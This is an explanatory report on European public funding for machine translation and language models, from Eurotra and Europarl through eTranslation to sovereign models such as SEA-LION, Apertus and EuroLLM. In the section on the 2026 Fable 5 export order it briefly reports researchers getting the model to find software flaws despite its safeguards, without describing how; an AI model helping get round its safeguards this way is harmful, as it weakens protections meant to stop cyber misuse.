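The translation company Lingtech eventually paid for a system based on Eurotra's technology. Maegaard's institute in Copenhagen built the system, PaTrans, to translate chemical patents from English into Danish. The developers made the analysis faster, simplified parts of the grammar, and added a program to recognise chemical formulae. They also made sure the system always produced some output. If it could not analyse a whole sentence, it translated the parts it had analysed and marked the result for the post-editor.

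Lingtech started using PaTrans in May 1994, and Maegaard reports that it cut the company's translator costs by 60% to 75%. The figure comes from the system's developer, but Lingtech paid its own translators and had good reason to drop a tool that wasted their time. PaTrans handled one language pair and one kind of text, with a general vocabulary of only about 6,000 words, so its scope was closer to that of Canada's weather translator than to that of the system the ministers had ordered.

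The main defence of Eurotra is that it trained people. Arnold and Sadler write that some member states had essentially no computational linguistics before it, and that almost all the computational linguists in those countries had trained in Eurotra or related projects. Their claim cannot apply to France or Germany, which already had established groups in Grenoble and Saarbrücken. Arnold and Sadler also took part in Eurotra themselves, and they name no countries and give no numbers.

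Oakley is a better witness because he thought the programme had picked the wrong people and neglected its users. Even so, he called the new research community its major achievement. He reported that several governments began to take a serious interest in their own languages, and that most of the institutes that had grown up with Eurotra outlived it. Desama's 1990 report offers some support, but Desama also noted that the research centres still differed so much in expertise that training had to continue. Neither Oakley nor Desama counted researchers before and after the programme, and nobody can say how many would have entered the field anyway as computers became cheaper.

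Eurotra's dictionaries and grammars are a weaker legacy than the people who worked on it. Maegaard says that for many languages these resources were the largest of their kind and that other European projects used them. Arnold and Sadler doubted how much of them could be reused, because the project had started without an adequate theory of what a dictionary entry should contain. Oakley regretted that Eurotra had not set a common standard for such resources, but he thought the contacts people made there and in similar projects had helped with the founding of the European Language Resources Association, which set out to make dictionaries, texts and recordings available across Europe.

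## European Union language technology funding after Eurotra

In the two decades after Eurotra's follow-up programme ended in 1992, the European Union (EU) gave up on building one large system from linguistic theory and instead funded collections of text, shared software and eventually its own translation service. By 1992, IBM was already training computers to translate using the records of the Canadian parliament. The European Parliament published its debates in many more languages. Because it paid to have the debates translated for members and citizens, researchers could get the text for almost nothing.

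### How debates became training data

The best-known of these collections is Europarl, which pairs the Parliament's debates with their translations. *Europarl* (Koehn, 2005) describes how Philipp Koehn of the University of Edinburgh built it. His program downloaded the debates from the Parliament's website, about 80,000 files for each language. The Parliament let anyone reproduce the text if they acknowledged the source, so he didn't have to negotiate permission. The program then matched the files by topic across languages and split the text into sentences, which is tricky because a full stop may only mark an abbreviation.

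The last step was to match sentences with their translations. The program did this by comparing their lengths, without using the meanings of the words. Suppose an English paragraph has sentences of 8, 20 and 7 words, and the German version has sentences of 9 and 26. The program pairs the first sentences with each other, then joins the other two English sentences because their total of 27 words is close to 26. Most paragraphs had only two to five sentences, so the program rarely made mistakes. Other errors came from the website, where four days of "English" debates from May 1996 were partly in French.

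By 2005 Europarl had roughly 30 million words in each of 11 languages. Koehn used it to train a statistical system for each of the 110 translation directions between them, which took about three weeks on a cluster of 16 computers. Eurotra's linguists had needed 72 transfer modules for nine languages and had built about half of them. The number of directions still grew with the square of the number of languages, but linguists no longer had to write a module for each one.

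The quality of these systems varied widely. On a BLEU scale of 0 to 100, translation from Spanish to French scored 40.2 and from Dutch to Finnish only 10.3. Finnish uses word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, so the Finnish text had about five times as many different word forms as the English. Each form therefore appeared less often, which made the counts less reliable. The test sentences came from the Parliament, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the systems would have translated a novel or a repair manual.

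The collection kept growing with the Parliament's output. *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011* (2012) describes a release with 21 languages and up to about 60 million words in each. The release pairs 1.9 million German sentences with English ones but only about 650,000 Estonian sentences, because the Estonian text starts in 2007. Irish and Maltese are missing, although both were official languages by then.

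### Moses, a toolkit that anyone could use

In 2005 Hieu Hoang, a doctoral student of Koehn's, started writing Moses, a free program that could learn to translate from collections like Europarl. It translated phrases, meaning any short runs of words, rather than single words. Eurotra's linguists had needed a special rule to turn "has just left" into *vient de partir*. Moses could learn from its training text that "has just" often corresponded to *vient de*, and its statistics for French would then favour the infinitive *partir* over the participle *parti*. It could not track which noun was the subject of a long sentence, which is one reason translation into German, with its case endings, was worse than translation out of it.

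Three successive EU grants supported the work. EuroMatrix, which started in 2006, received about €2.07 million, according to CORDIS's *Teaching computers to translate*. Its successor, EuroMatrixPlus, had a budget of €5.94 million and ran until 2012. The third, MosesCore, lasted until 2015 and paid for regular releases of the toolkit and for promoting it to companies. The projects also organised yearly shared tests of machine translation and week-long "MT Marathons", where students and researchers added features to the toolkit.

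The EU and US agencies both funded Moses. The University of Edinburgh's *The Moses Machine Translation Toolkit* traces the first public release to a 2006 summer workshop in the United States, funded by the National Science Foundation. Koehn (2007), in *EuroMatrix*, lists DARPA among the toolkit's other supporters. European grants kept Moses going after the workshop, and the two EuroMatrix projects together cost about €8 million, a fraction of Eurotra's cost.

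Moses spread well beyond universities. In *Moses MT Market report*, Ruopp and van der Meer (2015) name the European Commission, the World Intellectual Property Organization, SAP, eBay and Adobe among its users, and estimate that suppliers using Moses had about 20% of a $250 million market. Both worked for TAUS, an industry association that was a partner in MosesCore. Their estimate also seems to depend heavily on Systran, an old rule-based translation company that had added Moses to its software. They had to leave Systran out of their breakdown of suppliers' revenue by type because it would have dominated the figures.

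They also credit Moses with saving its users hundreds of millions of euros, a figure they get by multiplying the cost of writing the program from scratch, at least a million euros, by several hundred users. They concede that not all of those users would have written their own system. Better evidence comes from a Dutch translation company, which reported that Moses gave it usable translations of legal texts at 50% to 60% of the normal cost. Smaller companies rarely used the toolkit directly because it was difficult to install and had no proper interface. Instead, they bought products that other companies had built on it.

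### From the translators' archive to eTranslation

The European Commission had its own collection of translations, far larger than Europarl. Since 1995 it has stored translations sentence by sentence in a database called Euramis, so that translators can reuse passages that a new law repeats. The Commission's old rule-based machine translation service covered only 28 language pairs. Pilos (2011), in *Machine Translation at the European Commission*, reports that the Commission suspended that service in December 2010 and was already planning a new one.

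The new system, MT@EC, combined Moses with Euramis. *MT@EC* (Foti, 2012) describes how the Commission tested the system on its own translators, the group that had given up on correcting Systran's output in the 1980s. Volunteers tried the first version, which translated from English into the other official languages, and in May 2011 judged it useful enough for ten of those languages. The departments for those ten languages began to receive machine translations in their normal software. Seven more departments then chose to receive them, before the system had improved. Before introducing a second version, the developers showed translators output from both versions in random order and asked which was better. They wanted to catch any serious problem that the BLEU scores had missed, and they put the new version into use when translators reported none.

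Translators reported 58 kinds of recurring error. Portuguese had reformed its spelling, but the training archive went back at least eight years, so the system mixed old and new forms. The developers fixed this by updating the spelling in the old text before training. Translators also wanted the system to use the EU's official terminology database, but when the developers required this, the scores for Hungarian fell. The database records specialised meanings, so "Commission" was translated as *jutalék*, a fee for services.

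MT@EC opened in June 2013, and eTranslation replaced it in November 2017. eTranslation uses a neural network to translate each sentence as a whole instead of piecing together stored phrases. Its training data come from Euramis and outside collections, including text that a Commission initiative has gathered since 2015 for languages such as Maltese and Slovenian. Public bodies, universities, small companies and charities can use it for free. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) reports 124,999 registered users outside the EU institutions in 2024 and 992 language combinations, covering every pairing of 32 languages in both directions.

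The European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) shows how quickly use has grown:

| Year | Pages translated by machine (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 |
| 2019 | 95 |
| 2021 | 205 |
| 2023 | 197 |
| 2024 | 764 |
| 2025 | 890 |

Most of the 2017 pages must have come from MT@EC, since eTranslation had been open for only six weeks. The Commission's human translators and contractors produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025, so eTranslation now translates more than 350 times as much. The fourfold rise in pages between the last two rows does not show that readership rose fourfold, because other organisations' software can send text to eTranslation automatically, and a single website that translates all its pages may account for millions of them. The registered users and the departments that asked for the system are better evidence that people find it useful.

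The European Commission says Euramis now has more than 100 billion tokens, and is using it to develop a large language model for public administrations. That is a very large amount of carefully checked translation, but only about a tenth of the text Singapore used to train its first SEA-LION models, so the Commission will need much more text or an existing model to start from.

### Grading thirty languages

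While the Commission was building MT@EC, a network of 60 research centres called META-NET set out to measure how well technology served each European language. More than 200 experts contributed to its reports on 30 languages, published in 2012. According to *An Update and Extension of the META-NET Study*, by Rehm, Uszkoreit and colleagues, the experts graded each language from "excellent" to "weak or no support", on a five-grade scale, in four areas: machine translation, speech, text analysis, and basic resources such as dictionaries and text collections. To grade speech, for example, they considered the quality of recognition and synthesis, the subjects covered, the amount of recorded speech available, and the number of products.

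English came first in all four areas, though its support was far from perfect. META-NET announced that at least 21 of the 30 languages were in danger of "digital extinction" because support for them was weak at best. The phrase got more than 600 mentions in the media, but it went further than the evidence, because the experts had graded software and data, not whether people were giving up their languages online. The grades rested on the experts' judgement rather than on a shared test, and many of the experts worked in laboratories that would benefit from new funding.

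The update extended the comparison from 30 languages to 47, and Rehm and colleagues concluded from it that the gap between languages "keeps widening". This does not follow, because the 17 added languages were mostly small ones such as Breton, Frisian and Scots. Adding them would make the differences look larger even if nothing had changed for the original 30.

META-NET wanted a joint programme to build basic tools for every European language, but the response was piecemeal. It included the Commission's collection of text from 2015 onwards. In the Netherlands and Flanders, META-NET's reports led a parliamentary committee to invite a proposal for a new Dutch programme, according to *The European Language Technology Landscape in 2020* (Rehm, Marheinecke and colleagues, 2020). The committee committed no money, and nobody drew up the proposal. In September 2018 the European Parliament suggested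 more research and funding in a resolution on language equality, which passed with 592 votes in favour.

The next attempt was European Language Equality, which started in January 2021 to plan how all of Europe's languages could have equal digital support by 2030. The EU then funded a second stage, in which the project refined the plan and gave some of its money to other groups for feasibility studies and examples. The grants for both stages covered planning and small pilots but not carrying out the plan. The larger sums came later and went to large language models, including OpenEuroLLM.

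### Whether the gap has narrowed

Gaspari, Grützner-Zahn and colleagues, who developed European Language Equality's way of measuring support, reported that the imbalances had widened further since META-NET's survey. They counted the tools and data available for each language. Today it would be better to measure how well one general model works in different languages, since a speaker of Maltese no longer needs a separate Maltese program for every task.

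*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports how well nine large language models played 14 games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. In one game, a model has to describe a word without using certain related words. In another, two copies of the model negotiate how to divide some items. A program scores each model out of 100 by multiplying the share of games the model finishes within the rules by how well it plays those games. The table gives some of the results.

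| Model | English | German | Latvian | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed, American) | 91.8 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, American) | 84.4 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | 65.6 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight, Chinese) | 64.8 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 (open-weight, French) | 54.6 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

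GPT-5.4 played as well in Maltese as in English, which would have been hard to imagine in 2012. The open-weight models did much worse in the smallest languages, though DeepSeek was an exception in Maltese. Mistral-Large-3, from Europe's best-known AI company, scored less than a quarter as high in Maltese as in English. Small languages also cost more to use. The median language other than English scored 10% lower than English and cost 31% more to run. The extra cost arose because the models cut its words into more tokens or needed longer answers.

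The results have some weaknesses. Other language models translated the game instructions, and native speakers checked the translations in only six languages, not including Irish or Maltese. Each model also played the game only once in each language. But bad translations would have hurt GPT-5.4 too, so they cannot explain most of the difference between it and Mistral.

A single round of tests cannot show a trend, and nobody has applied META-NET's grades to these models, but the gap has almost certainly narrowed for people who use the best American models. It remains wide in most of the models that a European government could download and run itself. It is impossible to say how much European public money contributed to the narrowing, because the companies keep their training data secret. They may well have trained on Europarl and the Commission's published translations.

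### Quaero

Quaero, Latin for "I search", was again a large project with a national goal. It grew out of a Franco-German working group in 2004, and the French president Jacques Chirac promoted it as an answer to Google and Yahoo. The Register's *French Googleslayer gets the green light* (2008) quotes critics who called it "misguided and unnecessary nationalism". German engineers preferred a search engine for text, while the French wanted one for images, sound and video. Many of the Germans also disliked how focused the project had become on beating Google.

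Germany withdrew from Quaero around the end of 2006 and started its own project, Theseus, with €120 million in public aid. France continued Quaero with a consortium of 23 partners led by the electronics company Thomson. The five-year budget was €199 million, of which the French state provided €99 million. That was about twelve times the combined cost of the two EuroMatrix projects, though Quaero also covered video and images and included product development by companies.

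The European Commission (2008), which had to approve the French aid, described Quaero as research on the automatic processing of multimedia content and did not mention a rival to Google. Its reasons for approving the aid, quoted by Expatica (2008), included the "divergent interests within the consortium", which made private investors unlikely to pay for the work. This is a normal argument for a subsidy, but the divergent interests also suggested a risk for the project, because the partners planned to sell their technology to broadcasters, film companies and other customers who did not all need the same product.

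Quaero ended in December 2013 without a search engine that the public used instead of Google. Its researchers worked on speech recognition, translation and the indexing of recordings. They left behind several collections of annotated French text, a real legacy but a small one for a project of this size. One collection, of medical texts with the names of diseases, drugs and body parts marked, later served as data for an international shared test.

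### Small grants and small languages

The EU usually gives small grants to groups of universities and companies from several countries. Many recipients are unhappy with these grants, although Quaero's record might seem to favour them. Rehm, Marheinecke and colleagues describe an "immense level of fragmentation" in Europe, with many small companies that cannot grow beyond their niche. Their survey of national funding also shows that work easily lapses when a grant ends. Poland completed a national text collection in 2011 and had not updated it by 2020. Norway did not follow up a research programme that Rehm and colleagues call highly successful.

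They contrast this with the Dutch STEVIN programme, which started in 2004 and spent more than €10 million on one language. It paid for text collections, tools, and an agency to maintain and license them. Rehm and colleagues credit it with removing any immediate danger of digital extinction for Dutch. Iceland studied STEVIN before designing its own national programme.

But Dutch has more than 20 million speakers and two fairly rich governments behind it. Malta never had a systematic programme, and in 2018 its university could offer €50,000 for work on speech recognition. Still, over twenty years, small national and European grants paid for large text collections, dictionaries and a speech synthesiser for Maltese. Croatia had no funding programme either, and some of its language resources came out of European projects. Without small grants, these languages would often have received no grants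 at all.

The size of the grants may matter less than whether each one builds on the same work. The Moses projects were also funded by small consortium grants, but for nine years they improved one program that anyone could use, and the Commission then had a permanent reason to maintain a service built on it. A Maltese speech synthesiser from 2012 had no later project or service to carry it forward. Combining the small grants into one big project would not by itself have solved this, since Eurotra was a big project and its prototype went unused.

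## National models built on foreign open-weight models

Many governments that want a large language model now build on one that someone else has released, as users of the Moses translation toolkit built on existing software. Unlike Moses, these models usually belong to an American or Chinese company, which decides whether to release the next version.

The Sovereign AI Index, compiled by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists one project from January 2023. By mid-2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, including 41 from the previous six months, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers accounts for 59% of all projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. Among the newest projects, infrastructure accounts for 80%.

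The index counts projects regardless of size, so a $4.2 million grant for shared computers at the University of Cape Town counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud. Its project count and investment totals both include planned projects, and the index does not record how many people use the results.

CNAS published the index in April 2026 and updated it in August with data up to June. Between the two editions, the share of infrastructure and model projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%. Some sponsors may not have named their suppliers, so the rise is weak evidence of growing independence.

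Of the about 63 projects that involve models, 25 started from a model their developers have named, and 21 train from scratch, including several in Europe. The developers of the other 17 or so have not disclosed a base model. CNAS puts the from-scratch share at about 40% in its August article, although 21 out of 63 is a third. The number has more than doubled since the end of 2024, partly because governments fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off.

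Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 projects, and about three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company 01.AI also helped build Kazakhstan's national model.

### Teaching a foreign model Tamil

A developer who wants to adapt a foreign model to Tamil can start with its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer works from a fixed list of tokens, and if the list contains few pieces of Tamil, it breaks each word into many small fragments. The developer can add Tamil words and syllables to the list, but each new token needs parameters at the model's input and output, and these start out untrained. Developers commonly set them to the average of the parameters for the fragments the token replaces,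 then train the model until it uses the token properly.

AI Singapore, the government-funded organisation behind the SEA-LION models, skipped this step in its latest version, which it built on a model from Nvidia. As a result, Khmer, Lao and Tamil text takes about five times as many tokens as it did with an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). Training passages were limited to 8,192 tokens, so each held only about a fifth as much Tamil. Users also wait longer for answers, because the model writes one token at a time.

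The second step is to continue training on local text. For the third version of SEA-LION, the developers compared mixtures of text in small trials of 10 billion tokens each. They settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code, and trained on 200 billion tokens of this mixture (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *SEA-LION*). They included the English and code to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

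In the last step, the developers train the model on pairs of requests and good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. Ng and colleagues used 16.8 million pairs. About 9.5 million were mostly in English and covered reasoning, mathematics and code. Another 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages, but these were generated by Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The developers then merged the trained model with related models, combining their parameters to recover skills that training had weakened.

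On SEA-HELM, a set of tests that at the time covered Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 41.48 before adaptation and 61.84 afterwards. Google's Gemma 2 rose from 55.33 to 69.35. Adaptation helped both models, but the adapted Llama was only about 6.5 points ahead of the unadapted Gemma, so choosing a better base model achieved much of the gain that months of adaptation could.

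### Singapore's changes of supplier

SEA-LION is one of two models in a two-year, S$70 million programme that Singapore launched in 2023. The other, MERaLiON, specialises in speech. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* lists the goals as training local engineers, encouraging companies to use language models, and developing a base model suited to the region. The government has not tried to compete with the best models, and Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION "is not a frontier model".

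AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch partly because of copyright. Leslie Teo, who leads the work, told Computer Weekly that the team had used only non-copyrighted data and had decided against Llama 2 because Meta had not disclosed its data sources. Southeast Asian material made up 13% of SEA-LION's training data, compared with 0.5% of Llama 2's. When the team built the second version on Llama 3, it gave up control over most of the training data.

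The table shows what happened next. Its version 4 figures come from *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, and its version 4.5 figures come from AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.

| SEA-LION version | Base model | Supplier | Further training on text (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 200 |
| 3 | Gemma 2 9B | Google | 200 |
| 4 | Gemma 3 | Google | about 500 |
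| 4 | Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | about 100 |
| 4.5 | Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba | none |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Nvidia | 150 |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Nvidia | 33.5 |

The Singaporean share of the training is small. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), so the extra 100 billion were less than 0.3% of that. The change was also less final than TechNode's headline suggests. AI Singapore was already using Google's models alongside Meta's, and it released the Nvidia version less than a year later. In a talk summarised by SCB 10X, Teo described this approach as diversification and recommended it to national developers.

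For version 4.8, AI Singapore relied heavily on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The smaller model wrote an answer, and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra then calculated which tokens were most likely at each point. Training moved the smaller model's probabilities towards those of the larger one. The SEA-HELM scores of the 120-billion-parameter version rose in all seven languages tested:

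| Language | Nvidia's original model | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 |

The gains were largest where Nvidia's model was weakest, which is a good argument for adaptation. Burmese scores were still less than half as high as Indonesian scores, and the 30-billion-parameter version scored only 10.61 in Burmese. These scores, like the earlier ones for version 3, are weaker evidence because AI Singapore both develops the model and runs the test. Native speakers help write the questions, and the public leaderboard includes other developers' models, but no outside body keeps the questions secret and does the scoring, the way NIST did for DARPA's speech teams.

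The training took relatively little computing power. Further training of the larger model took 32 Nvidia H200 chips about 187 hours, and the later stages took a day on about 112 chips, for a total of roughly 8,700 chip-hours. According to CNAS, a South Korean consortium trained its much larger A.X K1 from scratch on at least 1,024 of the same chips for about 73 days. That is 1.8 million chip-hours, about 200 times as many. Neither figure includes salaries, data or failed experiments.

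SEA-LION's usefulness is harder to judge. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion powering AI tools for migrant workers, local businesses* reports that UN Women chose it for a service that will let migrant workers in Thailand file complaints in their own languages. The companies NCS and Good Bards use it to build products for their clients. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* quotes AI Singapore's head of partnerships, who credits the model with understanding the background of workers' legal disputes as well as translating them. But nobody has published figures for regular use, and these customers could probably have obtained decent translations from a commercial model.

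### The Emirates try both routes

In September 2025 MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *K2-Think* (2025) reports that the developers built the model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and concentrated on the later stages of training, especially for mathematics. Starting from Qwen2.5 let them work on reasoning without first teaching a model language and general knowledge.

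Four months later they replaced the Chinese base with K2-V2, which the university had trained from scratch (MBZUAI, 2026). The new version, K2 Think V2, has 70 billion parameters. The developers report in *K2-V2* (2025) that their base model outperforms a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size and comes close to a much larger Qwen3 model. If so, the university gave up little by dropping Qwen2.5. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* calls the new version "fully sovereign in its construction". The phrase can only refer to the model itself, since one of the university's partners in the release was the American chip company Cerebras.

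Another Abu Dhabi body, the Technology Innovation Institute, has trained its Falcon models from scratch since before K2 Think existed, but it also adapts existing models. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained one of its own models further on text by native Arabic writers, and recommends the method to organisations with limited budgets. The institute gets the same savings as Singapore without depending on a foreign supplier for the base model, but it had to pay to build that model first. Few governments could afford to do so. The Emirates and Japan together account for almost two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that CNAS has found.

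### What a government controls

The supplier of an open-weight model cannot withdraw or change the copies that governments have downloaded. A government with its own copy can also keep sensitive documents in the country. However, training the model further may weaken the supplier's safeguards.

A country that builds on a foreign open-weight model cannot make the supplier publish a successor. Without one, the old model would keep working but fall further behind the models that other countries use. Singapore has reduced this risk by keeping its most portable work separate from any one base model. Its instruction data and tests have remained usable through several changes of supplier. A tokenizer is less portable, as the fivefold increase in Tamil tokens shows.

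The two most important suppliers have already withheld the weights of some of their best models. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model as of September 2025, only as an online service, and Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Llama's popularity among national developers therefore reflects Meta's past releases more than its current plans. Nvidia has a better reason to keep releasing open weights, because countries that adapt its models need the chips it sells.

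Governments may also restrict the supply of open-weight models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Existing Qwen models would remain available, but Chinese officials could gain a say in the export of future ones.

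In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Their concern was American companies, but a ban could also affect a foreign company that wanted to sell the US government a product built on a Qwen-based national model.

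### Nineteen days without Fable

Users of closed models face a more immediate risk. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyber-defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

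The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws. An official gave a broader reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security.

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the June controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that "a license is no longer required" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned on 1 July.

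The case supports the argument for keeping a domestic model, since a service available to hundreds of millions of people disappeared within hours of a letter from one government. But SEA-LION could not have replaced Fable 5 for its most demanding users. A weaker model in reserve helps a government a lot with translating letters or answering routine questions, but little with cyber-defence that needs a frontier model.

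It is unclear whether the order was legal. The Commerce Department used a procedure that lets it tell a single company confidentially that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, because the user never sees the model's weights. Giving a foreigner the weights probably would be an export. The rules exempt software already in wide circulation, which should protect published models such as Llama 3.1. A new model is not exempt until its developer publishes it, so the government may have a stronger legal case for stopping an open-weight release than it had for cutting off Fable.

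## Language models trained from scratch with European public money

A government that does not want to depend on a foreign supplier's next release can pay to train a model from scratch. In Europe, three publicly funded projects have done this for dozens of languages at once. Swiss universities developed Apertus on a Swiss public supercomputer. EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM are separate projects that both receive money from the European Union. The table shows the largest model each project had released by early December 2026.

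| | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM-22B | Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 22.6 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | about 4 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Languages in training | 1,811 | 35 | 36 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| First released | September 2025 | 2025 | December 2026 |

The Apertus team published its own estimate of training compute. The other two figures are calculated by assuming six operations per parameter per token.

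### Apertus and the text it left out

The Swiss federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on the centre's Alps computer, using up to 4,096 of its 10,752 Nvidia chips at a time. The 2025 paper *Apertus*, by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, puts the main training run of the larger version at about 6 million chip-hours. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English.

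To respect the wishes of website owners, the Swiss team followed their robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Developers who obey these files usually follow the version that was in place when a crawler visited. The Swiss team instead checked the January 2025 files of up to two million of the largest sites. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from web collections going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

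That is stricter than normal practice, but it does not require permission. Sites without a robots.txt file stayed in the data, and authors had no say if someone else had posted their books. The Dutch project GPT-NL asks for permission first, and has signed a deal that gives news publishers a share of the model's profits in return for their articles, according to Euronews' *Which European countries are building their own sovereign AI* (2025).

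The Swiss team also tried to stop Apertus from reciting its training text. They left out 2% of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so it was never trained to predict those tokens. Whether a token was left out depended on the 50 tokens before it, so every identical copy of a passage had the same gaps. To test the method, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. When given the start of a planted passage, Apertus generally reproduced the rest no more closely than it did passages from books it had never seen.

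The model closely reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 test passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks. Those differences moved the gaps, so the model could learn from one copy what it had missed in another.

Apertus scored much lower than the best open-weight models of its size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in English, it got 69.6%, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters, got 87.5%. Llama also scored higher on the Swiss team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, with 74.3% against 67.2%. Apertus did better in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. Its BLEU score for translating standard Romansh into German was 44.7, against Llama's 35.6. It also scored higher when translating German into Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh,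 but got only 15.2 against Llama's 11.9. The team did not compare Apertus with any other model on Romansh, so another open-weight model might do better.

### EuroLLM's smaller team

Martins, Fernandes and colleagues introduced the first EuroLLM model, with 1.7 billion parameters, in *EuroLLM* (September 2024). The paper has 15 authors, from the Portuguese translation company Unbabel, universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris, and a few other organisations. The team released a 9-billion-parameter model on 9 December 2024, according to *EuroLLM-9B* (2025). By September 2025, the Apertus team was testing a preview of the 22-billion-parameter version.

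An EU research grant, a European Research Council grant and Portugal's recovery plan funded the project. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, provided computing time. The developers used a program to grade web pages for educational quality and saved the best pages for the later stages of training. They also trained the model on sentences paired with their translations, some from Europarl, the collection of European Parliament debates. Apertus also used Europarl, so both projects relied on the work of the Parliament's translators and the researchers who first organized the debates.

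*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) includes tests in the official EU languages. The table gives some of the results, all out of 100. For translation, a neural network scored each model's output by comparing it with the source text and a human translation.

| Model | Exam questions | School mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 65.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 61.7 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (American, fully open) | 68.2 | 88.8 | 74.3 |
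| Mistral 3.2 24B (French, open-weight) | 76.0 | 90.8 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (American, open-weight) | 75.8 | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (Chinese, open-weight) | 79.9 | 92.0 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM-22B beat Apertus on all three measures with about a twelfth of the training compute. In translation it was level with Google's Gemma, a good result for a university-led project. On exam questions and mathematics it was well behind the companies' models. The gap is probably larger than the table shows, because the developers ran these tests themselves and turned off the mode in which Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before answering.

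The EuroLLM team plans to move beyond text to models that handle speech, images and video, with 2 million chip-hours on Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

### OpenEuroLLM and its twenty partners

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 partners, including universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads it with the Finnish laboratory Silo AI. As ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* points out, the American chip company AMD had bought Silo AI the year before for $665 million, so an American-owned company co-leads a project meant to make Europe more independent.

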